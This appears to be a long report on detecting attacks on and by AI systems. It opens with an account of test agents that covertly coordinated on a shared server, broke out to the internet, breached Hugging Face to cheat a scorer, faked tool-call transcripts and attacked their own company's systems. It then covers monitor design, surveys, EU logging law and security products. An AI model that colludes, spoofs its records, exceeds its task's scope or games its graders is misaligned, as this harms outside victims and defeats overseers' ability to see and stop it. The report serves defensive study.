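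They then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the attackers accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test.

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as specified. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could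 cheat it.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told the company's security staff.

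On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning other machines for open network ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, but the responders apparently didn't discover this until July.

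The task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so an agent's search for open ports could look like part of the test. On most company networks, the same search would be a reason to disconnect the machine.

The agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control of the server. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and they let the tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents reached the public internet through the new server less than 47 hours after it came online.

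Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the weeks before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited METR's review to a short period in July. METR gives an earlier starting date of 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. The scope of METR's review did not include OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation.

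### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real problems from everyday noise in the signals from its security tools. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July, says that several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack. Hugging Face didn't raise the alerts' severity as it should have, so it didn't connect the signals while the attack was running. SANS adds that each early probe was too weak on its own for anyone to escalate.

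According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. An agent ran its first command there at 16:07. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative access across several clusters. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, by which time its security team had cut off network access, up to 58 hours after the first secrets leaked. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

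Part of the attack was hard to see in network logs because the agents sent their commands through public services. On each compromised worker, a script fetched a command file from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. A rule that blocked unfamiliar destinations would have allowed these requests, since reading datasets was the workers' job, but one that flagged requests made at regular intervals might have caught them.

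Hugging Face read most of the evidence afterwards. It recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, 44% of them from 11 July. The agents had encoded much of what they took, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face identified after working out the encoding. Some of the material was misleading. SANS describes events mixed with the agents' commentary and with test code that resembled malware.

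Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

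### How OpenAI found its own part in the attack

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. The alert concerned a separate break-in, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

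While investigating this second break-in, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same account on the outside service during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

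OpenAI held the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face held the traces of what the agents did on its servers, so neither company could establish the full sequence of events from its own records. Their timelines still differ in places. Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, whereas OpenAI dates full control of what seems to be the same machine to 11:34.

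Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and set off an alert, which led OpenAI to make the connection nine days after the first leak. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer, unless Hugging Face had recognised the server's name first.

### Reading 70,000 messages afterwards

The fullest record of the attack was on the Artifactory server. After the server was rebuilt, agents created a new message board on it by writing messages as folder names. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They shared stolen credentials, techniques and assignments. OpenAI saved a copy of the board on 20 July, but doesn't report that anyone was reading it while the agents were exchanging these messages.

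Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the reasoning that the models wrote before acting, but they had several weaknesses as evidence:

- **No exact times.** Each transcript had an approximate start and end, but no time for each action. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.
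- **Missing parts.** Resets of the agents' sandboxes erased some recent activity. METR believes it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- **Faked tool calls.** Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

In one of these, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means a different copy of the logs from the one it gave METR.

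The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents using the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Its figures for the board's overall size are probably more reliable than its summaries of what individual agents were trying to do.

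### Delays in other cases

OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Tests of Anthropic's and Google's models led to breaches as well. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

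| Event | Discovery | Who found or learned of it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange notes, from 12 May | About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | 5 August, at a security conference |
| Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory, 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI | 6 July, to the server's developer |
| Agents access the Medicare portal, 18 June | August | OpenAI | 10 September, to the Australian government |
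| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that break-in | 20 July | OpenAI | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | Anthropic | 30 July |

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and OpenAI's report to the government. OpenAI discovered the access on an unspecified day in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and knew about it for at least ten days before telling the government. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself and published within five days of the first leak. An organisation that doesn't notice such an intrusion depends on the AI company to discover and report it.

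These are only the cases that became public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which large AI companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

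### What a monitor of many agents has to connect

A trace links the steps taken to answer one request. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found the exposed credentials, another ran the first command on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others built on these results. Someone reading a single trace could have found suspicious steps, but could not have seen how large the operation was.

A monitor can start with whatever the agents share, such as a server. If the server records who wrote and read each item, the monitor can flag any agent that reads another's text in a test where they should work alone. Comparing every agent with every other one isn't feasible, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

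This requires a separate identity for each agent. Until July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same Artifactory credential, so investigators couldn't always tell from the server's log alone which agent had written a note. The rule also needs an exception for normal use, because Artifactory stores a package when one agent requests it and then supplies the stored copy to others. A monitor could compare each item's name with a list of published packages and flag any name that isn't on the list. This check would cover both the text files that agents used in May and the folder names they used in July, whereas a rule written for the text files would have missed the folders.

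A detector that learned what is normal from the server's own history would have worked poorly. The store that METR's copy of the board came from held about 18.8 million entries besides the messages, and fewer than 5% of those entries looked like ordinary package use. Training on this traffic might have taught the detector to treat the cheating as normal.

The monitor also has to compare the transcript with what the machine did. If the transcript contains a harmless command but the sandbox opens a connection to an outside server at the same moment, one of the two records is incomplete or false. Logs from network equipment outside the sandbox are more reliable, because an agent has to break into a second system to alter them.

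Finally, a monitor needs to connect each agent's requests to the scope of its task. In a hacking test, the content of a command is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since agents are meant to write attacks. But each ExploitGym task has one target and one permitted flaw. A monitor that stored the target and flaw with each agent's identity could have flagged the first request to a Hugging Face account without judging whether the request looked malicious. OpenAI's agents weren't told to attack Hugging Face in any task, so no such request could have been legitimate. This check is harder for an office assistant, because a user may ask it for almost anything.

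### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also stopped its workers from reaching the cloud service that had given the agents temporary credentials.

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the test environment and shut down the research model. It is adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that should set off an alert when an agent touches them. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. That monitoring had concentrated on programming agents used by its staff. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI is judging its own system on an attack it already knows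 about and gives no false-positive rate.

The rate matters less during an attack of this size than in the earlier base-rate example. Suppose that 20,000 agents are running, that 1,200 of them are on a forbidden message board, and that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 1,140 of the 1,200 and 188 of the others, so

precision = 1,140 ÷ (1,140 + 188) ≈ 86%

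On a day without an attack, the same detector would raise 200 false alarms. If staff spent half an hour on each, they would need 100 hours. They might also become quicker to dismiss an alarm during a hacking test, as the on-call staff did in June.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If the alert is urgent and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 11 July, a pause after an hour would have come too late to keep Hugging Face's credentials off the message board, where they appeared 26 minutes after the leak. It would still have come more than ten hours before an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

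The procedure still depends on people responding and following it. OpenAI is developing software that would end a test if nobody responds, and a severity scale that would make unauthorised contact between agents a reason to escalate. Under such a rule, responders would have had to escalate when they saw the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

OpenAI also reports that its products have protections the test lacked. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside their task when they ran with a commercial product's instructions and software. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts OpenAI tested it on. A deployer that builds its own agent on the same models gets these protections only if it adopts them or builds equivalents.

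## What practitioners ask for and what the law requires

Rao and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is probably the broadest account of what people who build, run and study AI systems say is missing from monitoring. It appeared in March 2026, but its three workshops took place in April and May 2025, before most of the attacks described so far became public. It covers monitoring for every purpose, so only part of it concerns attacks.

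### What the NIST workshops found

One workshop had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and the third had 157. These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues give the total as over 250 and don't explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the findings, which are problems that attendees raised rather than percentages.

The workshops are good evidence that a problem exists, but they don't reliably show how many deployers have it, mainly because of the mix of attendees. In the third workshop, where attendees could choose several roles, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. NIST staff also worked from notes and chat logs instead of recordings, and two reviewers sorted the statements into themes.

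Attendees didn't know which methods and tools to trust. They had no common standard to monitor against, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Another said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Which measures are useful depends on what the system is for, and one attendee said the lack of common measures made it hard to build a shared monitoring platform. Vendors add AI features to existing products so quickly that customers struggle to check whether they can monitor a new feature before staff start using it.

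Several questions were about what happens after an alert. Attendees were unsure "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", who is responsible for fixing the problem and who has the power to act. One didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2026, when its on-call staff investigated an alert and advised against stopping the test. A company that buys a better detector without settling these questions may learn of an attack earlier without stopping it any faster.

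Attendees also described AI use that they couldn't see at all. They couldn't tell what an outside application would do with their data. Staff who have an approved assistant may still ask another one some of their questions through a personal account. If an employee pasted a price list into that account, the company would have no record of the prompt.

Agents make investigations harder. Rao and colleagues report that identifiers for agents aren't yet standardised, and cite earlier work on why nobody can record the state of every agent in a large distributed system at the same moment. An investigator who wants to know which agent acted first may have to estimate the order afterwards, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts.

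Attendees repeatedly raised money and incentives. They said that thorough monitoring is expensive, especially for agents' long tasks and when a person has to review the results. One said that suppliers won't build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, and one attendee complained that efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Public lists of incidents are therefore a poor guide to which attacks are common.

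Rao and colleagues name only one obstacle specific to security monitoring, which is detecting deception by the AI system itself. A model might behave well only when it detects signs of monitoring. The faked tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts suggest this concern is justified. But people outside the victim's organisation started most of the attacks described so far, and Rao and colleagues don't list problems such as linking the accounts in a distillation campaign or finding poisoned training data.

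The paper lists other security problems, such as how to report flaws and incidents, among the difficulties common to all monitoring. Security also made up a smaller share of workshop attendees' statements than of excerpts from the 87 reviewed papers. The workshops therefore provide evidence of general needs, such as better logs and clearer responsibility, but little evidence of which attacks deployers most want to detect.

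### What engineers report

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common the problems are. It reports a survey of 91 people who work on machine learning systems. The researchers recruited 63 of them through social media, mostly with direct messages on LinkedIn, and the other 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Naveed also led the later review of 94 sources on monitoring.

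The sample is not typical of the industry. Of the participants, 35% were from Pakistan, 23% from Australia and 20% from the United States. These add up to 78%, although the paper's discussion of its limitations gives 85%. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and just over half had three years' experience or less with such systems. The results probably describe small teams better than they describe large banks or AI companies.

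Of the 91 people surveyed, 70% had encountered problems in live systems. Poor model performance accounted for 38% of the answers, slow responses for 25%, and security and privacy violations for 11%. The security violations included data poisoning, data leaks and model theft. The shares for the seven kinds of problem add to 100%, so the 11% appears to be a share of the problems mentioned, not of the people surveyed. If each of the roughly 64 people with problems had mentioned just one, 11% would be about seven people.

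In the survey, 77% of respondents monitored their systems. The paper's figures imply that about 75% of them had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who didn't monitor. Teams without monitoring may have had problems they didn't notice and so couldn't report, but teams may also start monitoring after something goes wrong. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

About 40% of participants said finding and fixing a problem took them three days or more, and only 16% usually did so in less than a day. The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for only two and a half hours, and the agents at Hugging Face gained administrative access in less than 13 hours. The comparison is rough, since a team would presumably treat a stolen key as more urgent than a slow model, but a routine designed for gradual faults would be far too slow for either attack.

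The participants' main complaint was the work that monitoring creates. They had to learn new tools, choose measures, set alert thresholds and deal with false alarms. Only 34% answered the question about problems, so the complaints may not be representative. Naveed and colleagues also asked the participants what they wanted improved. The top answers were automatic set-up, with 19% of the choices, and better monitoring of model performance, with 18%.

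The list of possible improvements didn't include security monitoring, although participants could write in their own suggestions. The survey therefore can't show how many participants wanted better detection of attacks. In a separate question about priorities, security received 8% of the choices, the same as privacy and fairness, while model performance received 12%.

The focus groups described earlier show how teams investigate a problem. Leest and colleagues held seven sessions in six organisations, including two with different teams at the same organisation. (The paper's conclusion mentions seven organisations.) Most of the teams had no map of their data's lineage, and one of these spent two weeks tracing a fault to a changed setting in how it loaded source data. Another discovered only after several months that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data. A few hundred poisoned examples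 could easily go unnoticed for as long, since they would usually be a much smaller change.

Many of the gaps were at the boundaries between teams. Data engineers checked the source tables, machine learning engineers checked the predictions and analysts checked the decisions, but a fault could pass through all three areas. One practitioner wanted checks wherever data passes from one stage to the next. Teams kept old versions of their code and settings but had no software to match a change with an alert that followed it. Such a match would have been valuable in the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious package arrived on McMahon's laptop only 11 minutes before he had to restart it.

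One team reduced its false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. This works for broken data feeds, which usually disturb several signals at once. But it would make some attacks harder to detect, because an attacker who disturbs only one signal would no longer cause an alert.

Neither study lists a security specialist among its participants. The participants were mostly engineers, software developers, data scientists and managers, who know a great deal about faults in their own systems but may never see the security team's evidence. No study of comparable depth reports what people who investigate attacks on AI systems say about the records they had and what was missing. Their views appear mainly in surveys by security companies.

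### Surveys by companies that sell security

HiddenLayer (2026), whose products include monitoring for AI models, announced that 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous 12 months. Its press release calls this "over a third", although 31% is less than a third. The release gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for the same research, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions more than 500 security professionals.

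If the sample was 250 and HiddenLayer chose it at random, the margin of error for the 31% would be

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 250) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

The true figure would then probably be between 25% and 37%. But HiddenLayer doesn't explain in the release or on the web page how it chose its respondents, and its customers or people already worried about AI security may have been more likely to answer. Some respondents may also have been unsure because another department handles breaches.

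The finding is still plausible, because a company that stores only prompts and final answers couldn't rule out a theft like that of the price list and would most honestly answer "don't know".

Two other survey results match what people told NIST. Of the respondents, 73% reported conflict inside their organisation over who owns the security controls for AI, which fits the attendees' questions about who should act, and 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash. It is unclear from the release whether the 53% refers to all respondents or only those with a breach, and whether the breaches involved AI.

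IBM, which sells security products, sponsored a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Because the study covered only organisations that had been breached, this figure doesn't measure how common AI breaches are among all companies.

The most widely repeated result from the same study is that 92% of the firms with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems, according to Joos (2026) in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. Joos gives no figure for firms without such an incident. If 90% of those firms also had inadequate controls, the 92% would be almost no evidence of what caused the breaches. A comparison between the two groups would be much more useful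 to a company deciding whether to spend more on access controls or on detection.

Access controls would have protected the open Ray clusters, but they would have done less against EchoLeak, which used the employee's legitimate access to internal files.

IBM found that the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Joos puts these entry points at about one in five affected companies, perhaps because he used a different base. The weakness was often in ordinary software around the model, as with Ray and LiteLLM. Victims are more likely to notice this kind of breach than a successful prompt injection, so its true share may be smaller.

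### What EU law will require

Some organisations will soon have to keep records whether or not they see a need for them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and systems built into products that already have to meet the safety laws listed in Annex I.

The duties for the first group were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The table shows the old and new dates from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, which includes automatic logging among the postponed duties.

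| High-risk group | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | Job applicant screening, credit scoring, critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, machinery, car safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the systems in the cases above would fall into neither group. The Act covers credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud model wouldn't be high-risk. An office assistant normally isn't high-risk either, unless somebody uses it for a listed purpose such as screening job applicants. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models such as Claude.

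Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. The article doesn't mention attacks, and for most systems it doesn't list what a log entry must contain.

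Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to rank them first. The log might hold the time, the model's version, a reference to the CV and the score. Whether it must also hold the text the model received depends on how a regulator interprets the requirement to log events "relevant for" identifying a risk. If the log lacks the text and the company has deleted the CV, nobody can find the instruction.

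Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum is of little use against evasion, because someone who alters their appearance to avoid recognition is trying to prevent a match, and the system doesn't have to store the image from a search without one.

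*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls record too little when people and AI systems share high-risk work. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion over who had delegated or checked what. Records of these delegations and checks could also help to investigate attacks. If an assistant had asked the employee to approve the email with the price list, an investigator would want to know what the employee saw before agreeing.

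**Log retention.** As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months would have been enough for EchoLeak, because a customer that learned of the flaw on 11 June 2025 could have searched back to 11 December 2024, which covers the whole time between Aim's report and Microsoft's fix. The second campaign against Ray clusters may have run for about 14 months before anyone reported it, so logs kept for only six months could have lost the earliest records long before the report.

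**Resistance to attack.** The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to detect attacks.

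The wording gives providers a lot of discretion. It doesn't set a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, so a provider could install one of the weaker classifiers in Liu's test and claim to have a detection measure. It also doesn't name prompt injection, although a hidden instruction arguably counts as an input designed to make a model err. Technical standards could fill in these details, but the NIST attendees' complaints suggest that there are still few agreed methods.

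Article 72 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime and to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Resistance to attack is one of those requirements, so providers should arguably look for signs of attacks as well as falling accuracy. However, deployers hold much of the evidence, and under the article they "may", rather than must, provide data.

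*Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, presents drift detection as a way to do this monitoring. Drift detection is a sensible way to monitor quality, but a monitor with SageMaker's default threshold can't detect an attacker who sends less than 10% of the traffic. A provider could therefore follow the guide and document everything properly but still miss such an attack.

The postponement may not cover every monitoring duty. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, providers of some AI products in the Annex I group have had to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. Providers in that group should therefore check whether these duties already apply to them instead of assuming that they have until 2028.

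### Eight needs

The list below combines practitioners' requests with gaps found in the cases. Most of the requests are about monitoring in general, and only some of the practitioners who made them had attacks in mind.

1. Teams need to link the records of one request across every layer and every team that handles it, so that nobody has to match them by hand.

2. Organisations need a current list of the models, AI services and agents they use, including those that staff adopted on their own. In HiddenLayer's survey, 76% said that unapproved AI use was definitely or probably a problem. The forgotten plug-in that brought LiteLLM onto McMahon's laptop is the kind of component that such a list should contain.

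3. Buyers need independent tests of detectors against particular threats, with recall measured at a stated false-positive rate. The tests should use data from tasks like the buyer's own, since Liu's results for the same detector varied greatly from one test set to another.

4. Analysts need few enough alerts to read, and enough context to judge each one. Useful context includes the account that sent the input, any recent change to software or settings, and ordinary events such as a sales campaign.

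5. Small teams need monitoring that they can set up and maintain without a specialist. The engineers in Naveed and colleagues' survey chose automatic set-up more often than any other improvement, and two-thirds of them worked in teams of ten or fewer.

6. Every alert needs an owner who has the authority to stop the system, and a plan that says when to do so. OpenAI introduced time limits for this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

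7. Providers, deployers and victims need an agreed way to share evidence during an attack, with limits that protect customers' data. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the story for several days, and most companies received no technical indicators from Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

8. Investigators need logs that go back far enough to cover an attack discovered late, while customers and employees need protection for the private text in those logs. Deleting full prompts sooner than the other records is one compromise.

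## What the tools on sale cover, and what they leave out

Companies sell many products for monitoring AI systems, and the product categories overlap. One vendor's observability platform may include a filter for harmful prompts, while another's security platform may also keep traces. Comparing products by the records they use is more useful than comparing them by category, because a product can't detect an attack that leaves no sign in those records.

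### Five types of product

| Product type | Records it uses | What it does with them | Attack it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-quality monitor | Model inputs, predictions and later outcomes | Compares them with a reference period | Altered payments that make up a large share of traffic |
| Tracing tool for language-model applications | Prompts, answers, document searches and tool calls | Links them into one trace per request | The theft of the price list, if someone examines the trace |
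| AI security posture management | Lists of models, AI services, agents and their settings | Flags unsafe settings | None directly, but it could flag an open Ray cluster |
| Filter on prompts and answers | Text going into and out of a model | Blocks or edits suspicious text | An email like EchoLeak's, if the filter recognises it |
| AI detection and response (AIDR) | Prompts, tool calls, log-ins and activity on devices | Connects them, raises alerts and blocks actions | A programming agent that reads a developer's passwords |

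Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor belongs to the first type. Phoenix, an open-source tracing tool from Arize, records document searches, model calls and tool calls, according to Naveed and colleagues. Once developers connect it to an application, they can read any run step by step. These records come closest to the full trace in the contract example. But engineers use such tools mainly to find out why an answer was wrong, slow or expensive, so someone still has to write the rule that flags an outside document followed by an email to a stranger.

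Posture management tools are most useful before an attack. They could warn a company that its Ray dashboard is open to the internet, if the cluster is on the tool's list, but they could not show whether anyone had already got in.

Filters, which vendors also sell as guardrails or AI firewalls, work while a request is in progress, so they can stop an attack. Their accuracy varied widely in the tests described earlier. A filter that checks only text does not record what a program did on the machine afterwards.

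Takeovers have made these types harder to tell apart. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, whose prompt classifiers appear in the tests described earlier. Cato Networks bought Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea a few months before launching its AIDR product. In April 2026, Cisco announced plans to buy Galileo, which sells tracing and evaluation tools. A company that wants only a prompt filter may now find it sold as part of a larger platform. This may save work for the platform's existing customers, but the filter will be harder to compare with others or replace.

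### How Falcon AIDR works

CrowdStrike is best known for endpoint detection and response, software that records what programs do on laptops and servers and can stop them. In December 2025 it launched Falcon AIDR to do something similar for prompts and answers (CrowdStrike, 2025). On 1 September 2026 it introduced a successor, Falcon Guardian, which keeps AIDR's functions and adds closer monitoring of agents on employees' machines (CrowdStrike, 2026).

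The product collects data at several points. The last column is an inference from the position of each one.

| Collection point | What it can record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extension for a web browser | Prompts that employees type into AI websites | Use on a phone or in an unsupported browser |
| Code library in the company's own application | That application's model calls | Applications whose developers haven't added the library |
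| AI gateway, such as LiteLLM or Kong | Requests that pass through the gateway | Requests sent directly to a provider |
| Proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools | Messages between an agent and its tools | Tools that the agent reaches another way |
| Amazon cloud logs | Past activity in the cloud account | Whatever the logs leave out |
| Sensor on a laptop or server | Programs, files and network connections | Agents that run on a provider's own servers |

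If the company built the assistant in the contract example itself and included CrowdStrike's library, the library can submit the contract's text for checking before the model reads it. If the detector recognises the hidden passage, the product can block the request and alert the security team. If the detector misses it, the product may still catch the attack when the assistant tries to send the email, because it also checks for confidential data.

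The second check depends on what the company has defined as confidential. CrowdStrike supplies detectors for personal details, passwords, keys, and source code in 26 programming languages. These don't cover a price list, so the company would have to write its own detector. The product can then block the text or disguise the sensitive parts. One method, format-preserving encryption, turns a 16-digit card number into a different 16-digit number, so that software expecting a card number still works.

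Guardian is meant to link records of prompts and tool calls to records of what then happens on the machine. Suppose a developer asks a programming agent to tidy up a project, and one of its files contains a hidden instruction to copy the developer's log-in keys. An ordinary endpoint sensor could record that a program read the keys, but not what led to it. A tracing tool could record the prompt and the tool call, though perhaps not what the program did next.

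A sensor outside the agent's control could also expose faked tool calls like those in OpenAI's transcripts. But the link works only for agents that CrowdStrike supports. According to CrowdStrike's launch blog, Guardian can discover agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, but the press release from the same day mentions only Windows and macOS (CrowdStrike, 2026). The difference matters to anyone who runs AI servers, most of which use Linux.

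Security teams can also use Guardian to decide which types of agent may run on company machines, to block harmful behaviour and to contain affected systems. These controls are for companies that use or build AI. A provider such as Anthropic also needs to link thousands of customer accounts to detect model extraction, and CrowdStrike's descriptions don't mention a way to do this.

### What CrowdStrike claims, and when

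*AIDR*, a 2026 white paper from CrowdStrike, divides a company's AI into seven layers, including data, models, agents and identities, and says that coverage of all seven is the standard "CrowdStrike meets today". Covering the data layer would include detecting attempts to poison training data, but the paper doesn't explain how the product would find a few hundred poisoned documents among millions of clean ones.

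CrowdStrike's other announcements give a less complete picture. In March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it was extending threat detection for AI agents directly from the endpoint (the user's device). SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) also dates endpoint protection to March. But a July blog post, CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), described the new system for monitoring agents through the endpoint sensor as "pre-beta", a stage before public testing. The announcements may refer to different functions, so a buyer would need to ask which ones work now and on which agents.

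The same caution applies to CrowdStrike's own AI gateway. It was still in pre-beta when Guardian launched, and the product page lists it as coming soon.

That page also has the main performance figures CrowdStrike reports: 99% "detection efficacy" for prompt attacks and a delay of 100 milliseconds or less. A footnote attributes both to internal benchmark tests, but the page doesn't name the attacks in the benchmark or give a false-positive rate.

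It also doesn't define efficacy. If the figure is recall, most alerts could still be false, as in the earlier base-rate example. If it is overall accuracy, it isn't very informative, because a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate when one request in 10,000 is an attack.

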